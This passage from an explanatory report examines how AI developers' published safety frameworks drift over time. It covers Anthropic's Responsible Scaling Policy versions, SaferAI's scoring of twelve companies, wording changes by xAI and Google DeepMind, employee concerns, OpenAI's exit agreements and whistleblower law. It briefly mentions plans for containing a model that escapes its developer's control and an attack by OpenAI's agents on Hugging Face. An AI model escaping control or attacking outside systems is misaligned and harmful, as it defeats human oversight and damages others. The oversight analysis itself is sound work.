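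The change would have looked unremarkable compared with other companies' conduct, because OpenAI had recently agreed to work with the weapons manufacturer Anduril, and Anthropic with the defence contractor Palantir. It looks larger compared with the terms on which Google bought DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the blog post, said in 2015 that those terms ruled out ever using DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes.

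### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks from its models. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to hold back a model that reached a dangerous level of capability until it had the safeguards for that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions up to February 2026. Reviewers can compare them by looking at when each version would allow Anthropic to do less.

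| Version | When Anthropic could fall short of the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was near |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The most ambitious safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, and "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

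Each version is a fairly modest change from the one above it, but together the changes turned what was a rare exception in 2023 into Anthropic's general position on the most demanding safeguards.

Anthropic announced the last step on the day it took effect, so nobody had to detect it. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, but conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

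Anthropic also took on new duties, including publishing a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, getting outside review of it. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, keeps old roadmaps online, and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to reach it. That last promise directly addresses drift, though Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments.

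Reactions to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but raised the concern that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that breaking the commitments officially now showed more integrity than breaking them silently later or changing the policy right before a release.

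Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter third level of safeguards. The revision narrowed the protection that level required against sophisticated insiders. An earlier revision had dropped a promise to define the fourth level before training models at the third. Critics complained that Anthropic had not drawn attention to these changes. They were smaller and more technical than the policy's 2026 changes, and much easier to miss.

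### Scoring the safety frameworks

Comparing documents by hand works for a few companies. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, used a more systematic method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each policy received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

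Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34% for version 2.2 of its policy. OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best available commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. Commitments to independent oversight were especially rare.

| Commitment | Highest scores | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk committee at board level | OpenAI and Naver 90%, Anthropic 25% | Nine at 10% or less |
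| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75%, Google DeepMind 10% | Ten at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%, Anthropic and G42 25% | Two at 10%, seven at 0% |
| Not interfering with outside evaluators' findings | None | All twelve at 0% |

SaferAI scored only what companies wrote. OpenAI earned its 90% for having a committee that can reverse management's decisions, whether or not the committee has ever done so. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company that came third of the twelve, write its framework. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

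Scores also depend heavily on the choice of criteria. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave it 21%. Such scores are therefore more useful for following one company over time than for ranking several.

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped its commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards. It also dropped the specific capability thresholds in its February draft. Between the draft and the final version, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking ability. Google DeepMind changed its statement that its safety case "will be updated" after further testing to "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and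 added a clause that lets it weigh a model's risk against the risk competitors' models already pose.

SaferAI found no clear justification for these edits. The companies may have improved their internal practice at the same time, or learned that the old commitments were badly designed. Still, a series of small, unexplained changes that all give the company more freedom is about the strongest evidence of drift that a public text can provide. The clause on competitors is especially worrying because it builds a moving baseline into the policy.

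More recently, in August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers' published plans for containing a model that escapes its developer's control, according to a summary by the design firm ZURB. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, largely because it had paused some work after an incident and described its steps. Anthropic and Meta came last, and Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had a plan at all.

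According to the same summary, companies publish so little partly because breaking a very specific promise can expose them to a deceptive-marketing claim. California's law adds to this pressure by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. The law gives outsiders something to enforce, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

### Where comparing texts fails

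A published revision may be an open decision rather than drift. To tell which, a reader can check whether the company announced the change, said what it was giving up, and gave reasons that someone could dispute. Anthropic's February 2026 revision meets all three criteria. Google's meets the first and third but only partly meets the second. The edits at xAI and Google DeepMind do much worse.

Even when each decision is made openly, a series of them can add up to a change that nobody decided on as a whole. Anthropic's 2026 announcement helps reviewers see such a change because the company goes back to its original 2023 aims and admits which of them failed. A company that compared each new policy only with the previous one would never have to admit that its original aims had failed.

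Practice can also change while the text stays the same, as happened with OpenAI's tax filings. The company described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in every filing from 2016 to 2023. Yet in 2019 it created a profit-making subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which was promised a share of future profits of up to 100 times its investment. OpenAI could fairly reply that the filings described the nonprofit, which still controlled the subsidiary. Even so, a reviewer who waited for the wording to change would have raised the alarm at least five years after the money arrived, and in response to an edit that made the description more accurate.

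A company can also adopt stricter practices after dropping a promise. Nine months after Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments, a spokesperson said the company had delayed training a new model to allow more work on security. A changed document therefore gives reviewers good reason to ask a company what it now does differently, but they can't learn the answer from the document.

Some evidence of drift is public. For instance, SaferAI noted that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests, even though xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Most internal practices leave no public record, so outsiders can learn about them only from the people who work there.

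### What staff have noticed

Tips uncover more frauds than any other method, and most tips come from employees. Some employees at AI developers have also raised concerns. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

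OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The account is strong evidence that insiders can see a danger and disagree with their leaders about it, but weaker evidence that they have nowhere to take their concerns. People who speak to a reporter anonymously may have no internal channel they trust, or they may have used one and lost the argument. The companies were evidently debating the issue, so management had probably heard the concerns. If so, these employees lack someone outside management who could act on what they know.

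It is also unclear how much of this concerns gradual change. According to Mills, recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. A source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributed a shift in thinking to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. These employees were reacting at least partly to sudden events, as Thiokol's engineers were on the night before the Challenger launch. The complaint that executives have lost touch describes a slow change, but it is harder to check.

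Fortune reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Another Fortune article that week quoted a claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, it counts against the idea that people grow used to danger, since senior employees have usually been exposed to it longest. But senior employees may also know more about the newest models, and people who resign in protest are not typical of staff.

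### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff can inform outsiders only if they are free to talk. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred anyone who signed from revealing that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

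Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to take back shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. The next month, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it was removing them.

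Comparing public documents could not have revealed OpenAI's agreements, because the company gave them only to departing employees. The terms also silenced the former employees best able to describe how the company had changed.

### Whistleblower protection now

Companies' promises to staff who speak up vary widely. SaferAI scored Anthropic's and G42's commitments at 90%, Microsoft's and xAI's at 75%, OpenAI's at 25%, and most of the others at 10% or less. In the version of its scaling policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer in charge of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI scored low because its safety framework mentions a whistleblower policy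 but does not commit to protecting staff from retaliation. The study did not count policies that companies publish elsewhere.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has barred developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform their directors and officers every quarter.

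Those protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Federal protection in the United States depends on what the employee reports. When Anthropic went public in November, for example, its staff gained protection for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders.

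None of these laws fits gradual drift well, because they require a breach or a serious danger, and drift may go on for a long time without either. In the earlier example, where the safety review shrank from two days to an afternoon, a member of the safety team can't easily argue that the change poses a specific and substantial danger. But if her company's published framework promises a two-day review, the shorter one may violate the framework, and the California law would then probably protect her report. If the framework promises only an "appropriate" review, she has nothing definite to report.
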